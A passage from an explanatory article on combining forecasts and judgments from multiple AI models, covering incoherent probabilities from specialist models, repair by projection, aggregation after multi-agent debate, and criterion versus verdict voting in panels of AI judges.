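The system needs to store only one extra number per member. Like the correction for averaging language models token by token, the method updates each member's weight after every step.

Millner and Heal (2018) make this point in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, in reply to Jackson and Yariv. They argue that the impossibility depends on also assuming that the group gives its members the same weights on every date. They give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner divides equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who ignores the past and again gives the twins equal weight will transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A planner who remembers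 the first division will leave Bertha's money alone, which most people would probably think fairer.

Memory is harder to justify when the members change. If a country discovers oil, the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, and they may see no reason to accept weights an earlier generation chose. Even in a fixed group, the most patient member gradually takes control. In the example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, the patient member has about 110 times the impatient member's weight after ten days.

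Pitis proposes a compromise that lets old commitments fade. For example, the system might take 98% of each weight from memory and 2% from the members' current preferences at every step. Pitis tested this on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to value playing one day in ten. The agent played once, worked for 50 days and then played every tenth day. By the standards of the first day, this plan was worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

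## Dividing one question among specialist models

Many AI systems divide a problem into parts and give each part to a different model, so no two models answer the same question. The models don't vote on an answer, but the combined answer can still contradict itself.

Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election. A system gets the first party's chances from Model A and the second party's from Model B, and both estimates are 60%. Each model is consistent, because each would have put the other party's chances at 40%. But the system's combined forecast adds up to 120%, which leaves it open to a Dutch book. A gambler could sell the system two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, with a ticket paying a dollar if its party wins. The system would lose 20 cents whoever won.

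Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured how often this happens. The measure, called the compositional residual, is the distance from the system's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. In the election, the nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%. Both numbers have to move by 0.1, so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. If exactly one of m outcomes will happen, the nearest coherent probabilities come from subtracting the same amount from each (as long as none falls below zero), and

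residual = |total − 1| / √m

The guaranteed loss on one ticket per outcome is |total − 1| dollars, or √m times the residual.

Other measures weight the same error differently. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a guaranteed betting profit, which is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. If a system gives an event 50% and its negation 52%, the residual is the same as for 99% and 3%, but the guaranteed profit is much larger for the second pair.

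### When consistent parts are enough

Kotawala proved that coherent members guarantee a coherent whole exactly when no constraint links one member's questions to another's, except those that the members' own constraints already enforce. In that case, members that satisfy their own constraints satisfy all of them. Otherwise, some combination of answers is coherent within each part but not as a whole. If each member gave its part of that combination, the system would assemble an incoherent result. The two answers of 60% are an example.

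A specialist that answers only one question can't contradict itself, since any single probability from 0% to 100% is coherent. Checking each specialist separately would therefore find no contradiction. Majority votes on yes-or-no issues need at least three linked answers to produce a contradiction, but a forecast assembled from different specialists needs only two, because no single specialist has to give both answers.

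The theorem doesn't show how often specialist models will give inconsistent answers. In one of Kotawala's tests, three models assigned probabilities of 72%, 25% and 3% to the possible settings of the novel that would win the 2026 Pulitzer Prize. The total was almost exactly 100%, even though no model had access to the others' numbers.

A system can avoid the problem by asking every model every question and averaging the answers. In the election, A's full forecast is 60% and 40%, B's is 40% and 60%, and the average is 50% each. This works because any average of coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent. The medians of the three forecasters who disagreed about the cause of an outage added up to only 60%, but their averages would have been one-third for each fault.

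With four models and four questions, averaging requires sixteen answers instead of four. It also mixes each specialist's answer with those of less expert models. A designer can give better models more weight, but the guarantee holds only if each model's weight is the same on every linked question. Giving each question to one specialist is equivalent to an average in which that specialist has all the weight, and the weights change completely from one question to the next.

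Averaging can also fail when members skip questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (2006), give this example:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% |
| q | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% |
| p and q | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% |

All three people are consistent, but the averages make "p and q" twice as likely as q.

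### What happened in 1,876 assembled forecasts

Kotawala took 402 question groups from *Consistency Checks*, 134 of each of three types: an event and its negation, two events and their conjunction ("A and B"), and two events and their disjunction ("A or B"). Another 67 groups came from the prediction market Polymarket. These were partitions, lists of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as the candidates in an election. Software randomly assigned the questions in each group to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. It did this four times for each of the 469 groups, producing 1,876 assembled forecasts.

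The design separates the effect of combining models from the models' own mistakes. Each model answered every question in a group, and software then adjusted that model's answers to make them coherent. For each question, the system took the answer from one model. Every model's full set of answers was therefore coherent, so any contradiction came from combining answers from different models.

| Type of group | Residual above zero | Mean residual, four models | Mean residual, one model in all roles |
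|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| Negation | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Disjunction | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Conjunction | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

(The means come from subsets of the groups.) In the worst negation, Claude Haiku gave an event 84% and Llama gave its negation 89%.

The types differ partly because the probabilities in a negation or partition must add up to exactly 100%, so almost any disagreement breaks the constraint. Conjunctions allow a range of values. If A has a probability of 60% and B has 70%, any probability from 30% to 60% is coherent for "A and B".

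Random assignment also lowers the share of negations with a residual, because a quarter of the time both halves of a negation go to the same model, which rules a residual out. Only about 75% of the negations could therefore have had a residual, and 66% did. With a fixed assignment scheme, the share with a residual rose to 98.5% for negations but fell to 36% for partitions.

The size of the residual depends on how much the models disagree. For a partition, let V_j be the variance of the models' probabilities for outcome j. The panel's average forecast adds up to 1, and random assignment makes the total vary around 1 with variance V_1 + … + V_m. The expected squared residual is therefore

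(V_1 + … + V_m) / m

apart from cases where the repair would push a probability below zero. In the election, each party's probability is 0.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.01, so the formula gives 0.01. This is right, because half of the random assignments use one model for both parties and have no residual, while the other half have a squared residual of 0.02. The observed averages for partitions and negations were within 7% of the prediction. A designer can therefore estimate the problem from the panel's disagreement before dividing any questions.

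Separate runs of one model can also disagree. When Claude Haiku filled all four roles, 22% to 60% of the residual remained, depending on the type of group. Kotawala argues that random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because the mean residual for negations rose from 0.025 to 0.096 at temperature zero, where a model's answers should hardly vary. The rise is puzzling, since nearly identical runs should fit together almost perfectly once software has made each of them coherent. For partitions, the residual fell by more than half at temperature zero, as expected. The evidence against random variation is better for panels of different models, where averaging 32 answers to each question instead of 8 left the residuals almost unchanged.

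Without the initial adjustment, the mean residual on partitions would be 0.312 instead of 0.098, so making each model consistent with itself removes most of the residual there. For negations, the adjustment lowered the mean only from 0.144 to 0.114, so most of that residual came from combining different models.

A stronger panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick had smaller residuals on average, but they were almost never zero. Of its 268 partition forecasts, 97.8% had a residual above zero, compared with 94% for the weaker panel, but the mean residual was 39% lower (0.072, down from 0.118). The mean is more informative because even a total of 100.1% counts as a residual above zero. About 43% of the stronger panel's forecasts had a residual above 0.05.

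### Asking the models to fix it

Kotawala tested several repairs on 100 further partitions, in which each model saw only its own outcome and software didn't adjust the answers first. In every partition, the probabilities didn't add up to 100%. For example, the models gave the four possible years of the next British general election probabilities of 32%, 23%, 72% and 74%, a total of about 200%.

| Repair | Mean residual | Residual above 0.05 | Forecasts made worse |
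|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% | |
| Web search for each model | 0.283 | 87% | 20 of 30 |
| Describing the partition in the prompt | 0.066 | 53% | 5 of 30 |
| Another model merges the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7 of 100 |
| Projection | 0 | 0% | none |

The web search and the prompt were tried on only 30 partitions, where the mean without repair was 0.260. Searching made things worse because each model found evidence for its own outcome. When the question was the world's population in mid-2027, every model's search returned recent United Nations estimates, and each model gave its own range a probability of about 70%. The sum of the three probabilities rose from 125% to 222%.

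In a related test with a slightly different panel, listing the alternatives in the prompt lowered the mean residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding that the probabilities must sum to 1 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes sense because a model that sets only one of the probabilities can't make them all sum to 1, though it can give its own outcome a lower probability when the prompt lists the others.

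In another experiment, the models received both the constraint and each other's earlier answers. The mean residual on 20 partitions fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but the residual rose on three partitions and reached zero on none. If several models detect that the total is too high, they may all lower their numbers, and nothing determines how much each should lower its own.

A planner with tools did much better. It could query the specialists any number of times before submitting a complete forecast. With Claude Haiku as the planner, only 3% to 5% of partitions had a residual above 0.001. With GPT-5.5, a frontier reasoning model at the time, none of the 200 forecasts had a residual that large. Those forecasts covered the same 100 partitions under two sets of instructions, only one of which mentioned coherence.

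This is the best evidence that capable agents can avoid the problem without a special repair. But the planner wrote all the final probabilities itself, so the last step was one member's complete output and the planner could check the total. It also made between six and seven calls to specialists for each outcome, where simple assembly needs one. In another test, a planner that could only choose which specialist answered each question, and couldn't change the answers, still had a residual on all 20 partitions, though the mean was about half of what random assignment gave.

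### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

Projection replaces the system's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. For the election, software subtracts ten percentage points from each party. This takes about a millisecond and requires no further model calls. No method can leave a smaller residual, because projection reduces it to zero. Projection also had an advantage over the prompts and the merging model, because the software was given the exact constraint, while the models had to work it out from ordinary language.

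But projection can also make forecasts more accurate. If the first party wins, the total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 for the original forecast and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 after projection. The improvement is the same if the second party wins. In general, the total squared error falls by at least the square of the residual, whatever the outcome, because the true answers are coherent.

*Bounding Compositional Incoherence in Foundation Models*, another version of Kotawala's study, reports that projection lowered the average squared error on questions with known outcomes by up to 0.014, from a little over 0.2. The error rose slightly for disjunctions, though this could be due to chance. Kotawala suggests that a few of the recorded outcomes contradicted each other, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

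People repaired human forecasts this way long before language models. Osherson and Vardi proposed moving a panel's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, but finding that set is NP-hard in general. Predd and colleagues made the method practical by repairing a few linked forecasts at a time, such as those for two events and their conjunction, and repeating the process until the forecasts stopped changing. They repaired 1,598 forecasts from 47 business students in about ten seconds, while an earlier method had taken hours. The repaired forecasts had a lower squared error than plain averages on all five sets of human forecasts they tested. This method guarantees coherence only within each small group of forecasts, so contradictions that span several groups can remain.

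"Nearest" also depends on how one measures distance. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares squared distance, which changes every probability in a partition by the same amount, with a measure from information theory that multiplies them all by the same factor. The choice can matter a great deal. In Kotawala's worst partition, four models forecast which kind of AI startup would have the largest American stock-market launch of 2026:

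| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 39% | 73% | 67% | 71% | 250% |
| Same amount subtracted | 1.5% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 33.5% | 100% |
| Same factor applied | 15.6% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 100% |

Subtraction nearly rules out an outcome to which its specialist model assigned a 39% probability. This is reasonable if every model overstated its outcome's probability by about the same number of percentage points, but not if they overstated in proportion. The constraint alone doesn't show which happened.

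Pettigrew's results give a designer one basis for choosing between subtraction and rescaling as ways to repair forecasts. If a system combines forecasts with an ordinary average, repairing by subtraction gives the same result whether the system repairs its members' forecasts before combining them or repairs the combined forecast afterwards. The same holds for rescaling with a geometric average. With the opposite pairings, the order can change the result.

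### How much the contradictions matter

Most of Kotawala's forecasts came from simulated systems in which software assigned linked questions to models at random. A sensible designer forecasting an election would ask one model about all the candidates. The danger is greater when nobody notices the link, as when one agent estimates a project's chance of finishing by June and another estimates its chance of finishing later. The experiments don't show how often real systems divide questions like this.

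The residual and the projection also need a list of constraints. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the inequalities that coherent probabilities must satisfy for a given set of events, but someone still has to specify the events and how they relate. This is feasible when agents fill in forms with fixed fields, but in ordinary text a program would first have to detect that "done by June" and "delayed until autumn" exclude each other.

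Many of the contradictions were tiny. In about half of the forecasts with known outcomes, the residual was 0.004 or less, which means that the probabilities in a two-outcome forecast added up to within about half a percentage point of 100%. In the worst quarter, the residual was above 0.154, which puts a two-outcome total at least 22 points off. A system could call for a repair or human review only when the residual exceeds some threshold. A threshold of about 0.15 would have flagged a quarter of the forecasts and caught 91% of those with the largest betting losses.

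Those losses depend heavily on what bettors do with the probabilities. Kotawala first assumed that they divide their money among the answers in proportion to the system's numbers. Projection improved their results by 0.115 nats per bet, or about 12% more money after each bet on a geometric average. But dividing money in proportion already partly repairs the probabilities, because the shares always add up to 100%. For partitions and negations, the test compares subtraction with rescaling, so it provides little evidence of how much bettors lose when a contradiction is left alone. When the bettors used stricter methods to correct the probabilities themselves, the gain from projection shrank to 0.006 nats, and its confidence interval included zero. A user who acts directly on separate numbers, as in the sale of the two election tickets, has no such protection.

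No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with several models. The closest evidence comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who asked 15 models about stock returns, one question per session, and collected 365,100 answers. A bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' accuracy differed much less. Each model's answers were compared only with its own other answers, so the study supports the idea that separate questioning produces incoherent forecasts but doesn't measure what mixing models adds.

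Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also tested single models, asking related questions both in separate chats and in one chat. The models generally broke the rules of probability when updating their beliefs on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. This fits the success of the GPT-5.5 planner, and suggests that results from models with reasoning turned off may overstate the problem for current agents that can check their own arithmetic. But a specialist that never sees the other specialists' numbers can't check what they add up to.

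## Combining answers and reasons after a debate

Models that can read each other's work can sometimes detect inconsistencies between their answers. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's arguments, and may revise their answers over one or more rounds. The system then produces one result by combining their final answers, combining the individual steps of their reasoning, or summarizing what they agree on.

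Suppose three agents have read a contract and some timesheets, and still disagree after a debate about how much a client owes.

| | Hourly rate | Hours | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $60 | 2 | $120 |
| Agent 2 | $60 | 3 | $180 |
| Agent 3 | $40 | 3 | $120 |
| Most common | $60 | 3 | $120 |

Agents 1 and 3 form a majority for $120, but each believes the other has both the rate and the number of hours wrong. All three agents give different arguments, so no argument has a majority. If the system picks the most popular version of each step, it reports that three hours at $60 come to $120, which is incorrect and which no agent said. If it multiplies the most popular rate by the most popular number of hours, it gets $180, a bill that two of the three agents reject.

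*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) distinguishes inferences that individuals make from inferences that only the group makes. Each agent does the multiplication under a conclusion-based rule, while the group does it under a premise-based rule. In the stitched argument, neither the agents nor the group make the inference, so nobody notices that it fails.

A system that reports only "$120" can't contradict itself, but it may be unable to explain the figure well. It could attach Agent 1's argument, which is consistent but has only one supporter. Some systems vote on answers and reasons separately. In *DRAssist* (2025), three language models assess a dispute and decide by majority vote which party has the stronger case, which demands to accept and which arguments are strong. These votes allow the system to side with a party even after rating most of that party's arguments as weak.

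### Comparing arguments where they diverge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a system called AgentAuditor that compares arguments instead of counting answers. The most popular argument may only be the most common error. AgentAuditor works like this:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into single steps.
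2. It merges steps that are similar in meaning. The arguments then form a tree, with a shared trunk where they agree and branches where they part.
3. At each fork, a language model acting as auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the better facts and logic and the better fit to the problem.
4. If the auditor is unsure, the system keeps several branches open and compares the complete arguments at the end.

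For the client's bill, the auditor would first compare $60 with $40. If it chose $60, it would then compare two hours with three. If the documents support $60 and three hours, the system answers $180, although only one agent gave that answer. It can't claim that three hours at $60 come to $120, because every complete path through the tree is some agent's whole argument. However, this protection depends on how the software merges steps. If it treats "the rate is $60" and "the rate is $40" as the same step because the sentences look alike, the tree no longer shows the disagreement.

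Yang and colleagues tested the auditor with five debate systems on three sets of math problems and one general knowledge test. On average, it was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and 1.5 to 2.2 points more accurate than a model that read all the arguments in full. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time on school problems and 82% on competition problems. It also overturned correct majorities, about 3% of them on school problems and 8% on competition problems. Part of the improvement came from training the auditor on cases where the majority had been wrong.

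The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the better ones benefited less. On school problems, the auditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a weak Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with the best Qwen model, which already got more than 92% right. Harder problems might leave current models more room for improvement, but we can't tell from these tests.

### What an agreed summary leaves out

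All three agents accept that the client owes at least $120. A summary limited to this point is consistent, but it doesn't give the exact amount needed for an invoice.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how much detail is lost in debates. They used GPT-5 to break 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short facts and to mark as critical any fact whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no. After each of three rounds, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' answers.

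By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose replies. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models tested, lost the most. Some of this loss comes from rewriting an answer several times. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds when they had no contact, and 68% when they all read each other's replies.

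A summary could include every fact that at least one agent still mentions, or only those that all of them mention. The researchers asked GPT-5 whether each set of facts would give a misleading picture of the original case. After three rounds, the larger set was misleading for 58% of the news stories and 65% of the dilemmas, while the shared set was misleading for 90% and 97%. The shared set was almost as misleading after one round, probably because the agents had started with different facts and never had many in common.

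A consistency check wouldn't catch this problem, because leaving facts out doesn't create a contradiction. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical.

A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. The mixed group may have done better just because it had better members, not because they were different models, since groups made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept 62% to 72%.

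Agents' own statements of agreement are also a poor basis for a summary. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But 92% to 97% of their final choices matched their initial ones. Someone who summarized a friendly debate from its transcript could easily report a consensus that the instructions had produced.

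### Who speaks first

Whether models answer simultaneously or in turn can also change the outcome of a debate. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the poster was to blame or that nobody was. In simultaneous debates, the models gave their first verdicts before seeing each other's. In turn-by-turn debates, each model read the verdicts of those before it.

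GPT rarely changed its verdict in simultaneous debates, but it seemed to defer to earlier speakers in turn-by-turn ones. In the simultaneous debates, it changed its first verdict in at most 3% of the dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. In the first round of turn-by-turn debates, Claude and GPT agreed on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude spoke first and about 40% when GPT did, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. According to the researchers' statistical model, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing it by 8.7, Gemini's by 5.2 and Claude's by 1.05.

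This is a form of path dependence, but it doesn't depend on logical links between questions, because the first speaker changes the next one's opinion even on a single question. Each experiment ran only once and used models that are now old, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to current systems. A designer can keep the first speaker from influencing the other agents' opening answers by collecting them all before any agent reads another's.

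### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

There is a more hopeful argument for debate, which doesn't require the members to reach the same conclusion. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argued that deliberation can promote the conditions under which a group can make meaningful decisions. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, breaks the mechanism into three steps:

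1. Discussion leads the members to see the choice in terms of one common dimension, such as cost against the environment.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each member picks a favorite position and likes other options less the further they are from it.

Rankings that fit this pattern are called single-peaked. They rule out majority cycles because the middle member's favorite beats every other option in a majority vote. Single-peakedness is the counterpart for rankings of being able to order reviewers from lenient to strict, and it works for a similar reason.

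Suppose three people rank coal, gas and wind power.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| Person 2 | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| Person 3 | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. The three people then realize that they are trading cost against cleanliness, and that gas is in the middle on both. Person 3, who cares most about clean air, moves gas ahead of coal. Majorities now prefer gas to both coal and wind, although each person still has a different favorite.

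*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this on people. In nine Deliberative Polls, random samples of the public received balanced briefing materials and spent a weekend discussing policy with each other and with experts. For each of thirteen issues, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most participants' rankings. The share of participants whose rankings fitted that order rose by ten percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, but didn't rise on prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy.

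Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues, so the participants did not simply come to want the same thing. The shift toward single-peaked rankings was larger among people who ended the weekend well informed (15 points, against 5 for the rest). This difference matters because people can also acquire single-peaked rankings by copying politicians they like, without thinking about the dimension.

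The weak point is the requirement of a single dimension. The three reviewers of the program change already agree that they disagree about two questions, whether it works and whether it is safe, yet their majority answers are inconsistent. More discussion of the same kind wouldn't help unless it changed someone's answers or showed that both questions depended on one underlying issue. List cites critics who say that many political issues don't fit on a single dimension, and replies that less demanding patterns also prevent majority cycles, but admits that it is harder to say why discussion would produce those patterns.

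List also describes a theorem that treats a discussion as a function from everyone's initial rankings to their final ones. Suppose the function accepts any initial rankings, always produces proper rankings, leaves a unanimous group unchanged, and doesn't always ignore what a person thought beforehand. Suppose also that each person's final ranking of any two options depends only on how the group initially ranked those two. With three or more options, the only function that meets these conditions changes nobody's mind. A similar result holds for yes-or-no judgments.

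The last condition is the natural one to give up, but giving it up opens the discussion to manipulation, just as giving up issuewise independence does. Agents can also mislead each other about facts. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each group false information about a news story, 59% of the final outputs repeated it, even though GPT-4.1 recognized all of the false claims when it was given the full article.

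### Whether AI debates have this effect

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) is the closest test. It covers 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents considered one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The groups used models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and some mixed models from several companies. In 1,320 runs, the agents took a survey, discussed the topic for two rounds, and took the survey again. In the other 660, which served as a baseline, they took the survey twice with no discussion.

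In each survey, the agents rated statements about what matters and ranked several policies. The Deliberative Reason Index then measures whether agents who agree about what matters also agree about policy. For every pair of agents, it takes the correlation between their ratings, c, and the correlation between their rankings, r. The index is

1 − 2 × (average of |c − r| over all pairs)

If the correlation between two agents is 0.8 for their ratings and 0.3 for their rankings, the index for that pair is 0. If the two correlations are equal, the index is 1, even when the agents disagree about everything.

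Discussion with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised the index by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The confidence interval for the comparison with the baseline included zero. The best result, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

The agents also disagreed little to begin with. Their initial survey answers were only about a third as far apart as those of the human participants. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' views, which made them more diverse than the humans. They then moved closer on what matters but not on policy. The index didn't improve, so the agents' reasons were no better connected to their choices than before, even though this pattern resembles the hoped-for result, in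 which people share a view of the problem and still disagree about the solution.

Even a large rise in the index wouldn't show that debate prevents contradictions. Before the discussion, any two of the three rankings of coal, gas and wind have a correlation of −0.5. If the three people's ratings of what matters also have correlations of −0.5, the index is 1, its highest value, but the majority's preferences still form a cycle. This can happen because the index measures whether reasons match choices, while the argument about cycles depends on the choices lying along a common line.

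Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates offer a little indirect evidence. A separate model listed the values each agent appealed to, such as honesty or personal autonomy. When agents who had disagreed at first reached the same verdict, the overlap between their values grew by 30% to 60%. When they went on disagreeing, it grew by only 6% to 17%. The hopeful argument is about agents who go on disagreeing, and the debates did little to bring those agents' reasons together. This test is rough, because two agents who both see a dilemma as a conflict between honesty and kindness might well cite different values.

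### Consistency through conformity

Debate can also remove contradictions by making the members alike. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulated agents who influenced each other's rankings before a vote. A moderate range of influence made majority cycles less likely. With a very wide range, the majority was consistent only when nearly all the agents voted the same way.

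Copying doesn't even guarantee consistency. If each of the three reviewers adopts the majority's answer to each question separately, all three end up believing that the change works, is safe and must be rejected, a contradiction that was previously only in the group's report.

Conformity also doesn't reliably favor the better argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study involved 507 people in total and used several weaker models as judges. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among models judging without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

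The researchers then let groups of judges talk after the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, and a judge in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, a lone correct judge gave in more often (26%) than a lone incorrect judge (18%). In panels of different models, the lone correct judge gave in less often (19%) than the lone incorrect one (26%). *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also found that a strong agent seeking consensus with a weaker one dropped its correct judgment.

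Carro and colleagues told the model judges beforehand what to believe about each topic, so the results partly measure how firmly a model sticks to an assigned role. When nobody asked the models to agree, they sometimes hardly changed their positions. Qian's models mostly kept their initial choices, and the survey answers of Flechtner's agents drifted slightly apart. How much models conform seems to depend heavily on the instructions, the order of speaking and the mix of models.

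These studies measure accuracy, surviving facts, changes of mind, or the match between reasons and choices. None counts logical contradictions in the combined output of an AI debate, and no published count appears to exist. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes recent work that applies social choice theory to AI debate, but that work concerns confidence, specifically when it is safe to commit to a debate's outcome.

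Researchers could easily count how often the majority's answers are inconsistent before and after a debate. They would ask every agent for its verdict and its answer on each reason at both points, discard agents that contradict themselves, and check the majority's answers for consistency. For rankings, much of the data already exists. Flechtner's surveys recorded how all five agents in each group ranked the policies before and after discussion. That is enough to check for majority cycles and to see whether any that disappeared did so because the agents' rankings came to fit a common ordering of the policies or because the rankings became identical.

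## Panels of AI judges: voting on criteria or on the verdict

Many systems ask several models to judge a piece of work against written criteria instead of debating it. Suppose the work is acceptable only if it meets every criterion. Under the premise-based rule, or criterion voting, the panel votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results. Under the conclusion-based rule, or verdict voting, each judge reaches a verdict and the panel counts only those verdicts.

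Voting on the criteria and voting on the verdict can give opposite results from the same judgments. The three reviewers of the program change accept it if they vote on the criteria and reject it if they vote on the verdict.

When work must meet every criterion and the number of judges is odd, criterion voting can accept work that verdict voting rejects, but not the reverse. If a majority of judges accept the work, that majority also accepts every criterion, so criterion voting accepts it too. The direction reverses when meeting any one criterion is enough. Suppose a monitor should block any output that is harmful or misleading. If one judge finds an output only harmful, another finds it only misleading and the third finds nothing wrong, verdict voting blocks it and criterion voting lets it through.

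### Which mistake costs more

Suppose three independent judges are each right about each of two criteria with probability 0.8. The majority is right about a given criterion with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If both criteria hold, criterion voting accepts the work with probability 0.896², or 80.3%. Each judge alone accepts it with probability 0.64, so verdict voting accepts it with probability 0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36, or 70.5%. The other cases work the same way.

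| Criteria that hold | One judge accepts | Criterion voting accepts | Verdict voting accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Exactly one | 16% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither | 4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Both methods beat a single judge in every row. Criterion voting rejects good work less often than verdict voting but accepts bad work more often. The gap between the two methods in each row is the probability that a panel's votes on the criteria contradict its vote on the verdict.

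A designer choosing between the two methods only needs to consider the cases where they disagree. On a panel of three, each criterion then has two votes for it and one against. If half of all work meets each criterion, independently of the other, each criterion is 80% likely to be met after a 2–1 vote, and both are 64% likely to be met. Accepting the work, as criterion voting does, is therefore right in 64% of the disagreements. Criterion voting is better if accepting bad work and rejecting good work are equally bad, but verdict voting is better if accepting bad work is more than about 1.8 times (0.64/0.36) as bad as rejecting good work.

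Which method is better also depends on the quality of the work being judged. If only 30% of the work meets each criterion, both criteria hold in 40% of the cases where the two methods disagree, so voting on the verdict is better even when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

A system could also have a person decide the items on which the two voting methods disagree. In the example where half of the work meets each criterion, these would be fewer than 4% of all items. If the person always decided correctly, the system would reject good work as rarely as criterion voting does and accept bad work as rarely as verdict voting does.

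Longer lists of criteria widen the gap. With ten criteria and judges who are right about each 90% of the time, criterion voting accepts 75% of work that meets them all, while verdict voting accepts 28%. For work that fails one of the ten, the acceptance rates are 2.2% and 0.4%. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) warns of the same difficulty for a single model, since one wrong judgment among many criteria is enough to exclude a relevant study.

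Changing the number of votes required also trades one mistake for the other. *SciLitBench* (2026) tested panels of models that decide which papers to include in a literature review. The panels included nearly everything when the threshold was low and became too restrictive when it was high. For screening, the researchers chose a lenient combination that found every relevant paper, although only 27.5% of the papers it selected were relevant. It still cut the human reviewers' work by about 90%. Missing a study was the worse mistake because people would check the selected papers.

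*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* notes that the vote on premises need not be a majority vote, so thresholds can also differ between criteria. If all three judges must agree that a change is safe, but only two must agree that it works, the panel accepts a working but unsafe change 0.7% of the time instead of 9.3%. But it accepts only 46% of good changes.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

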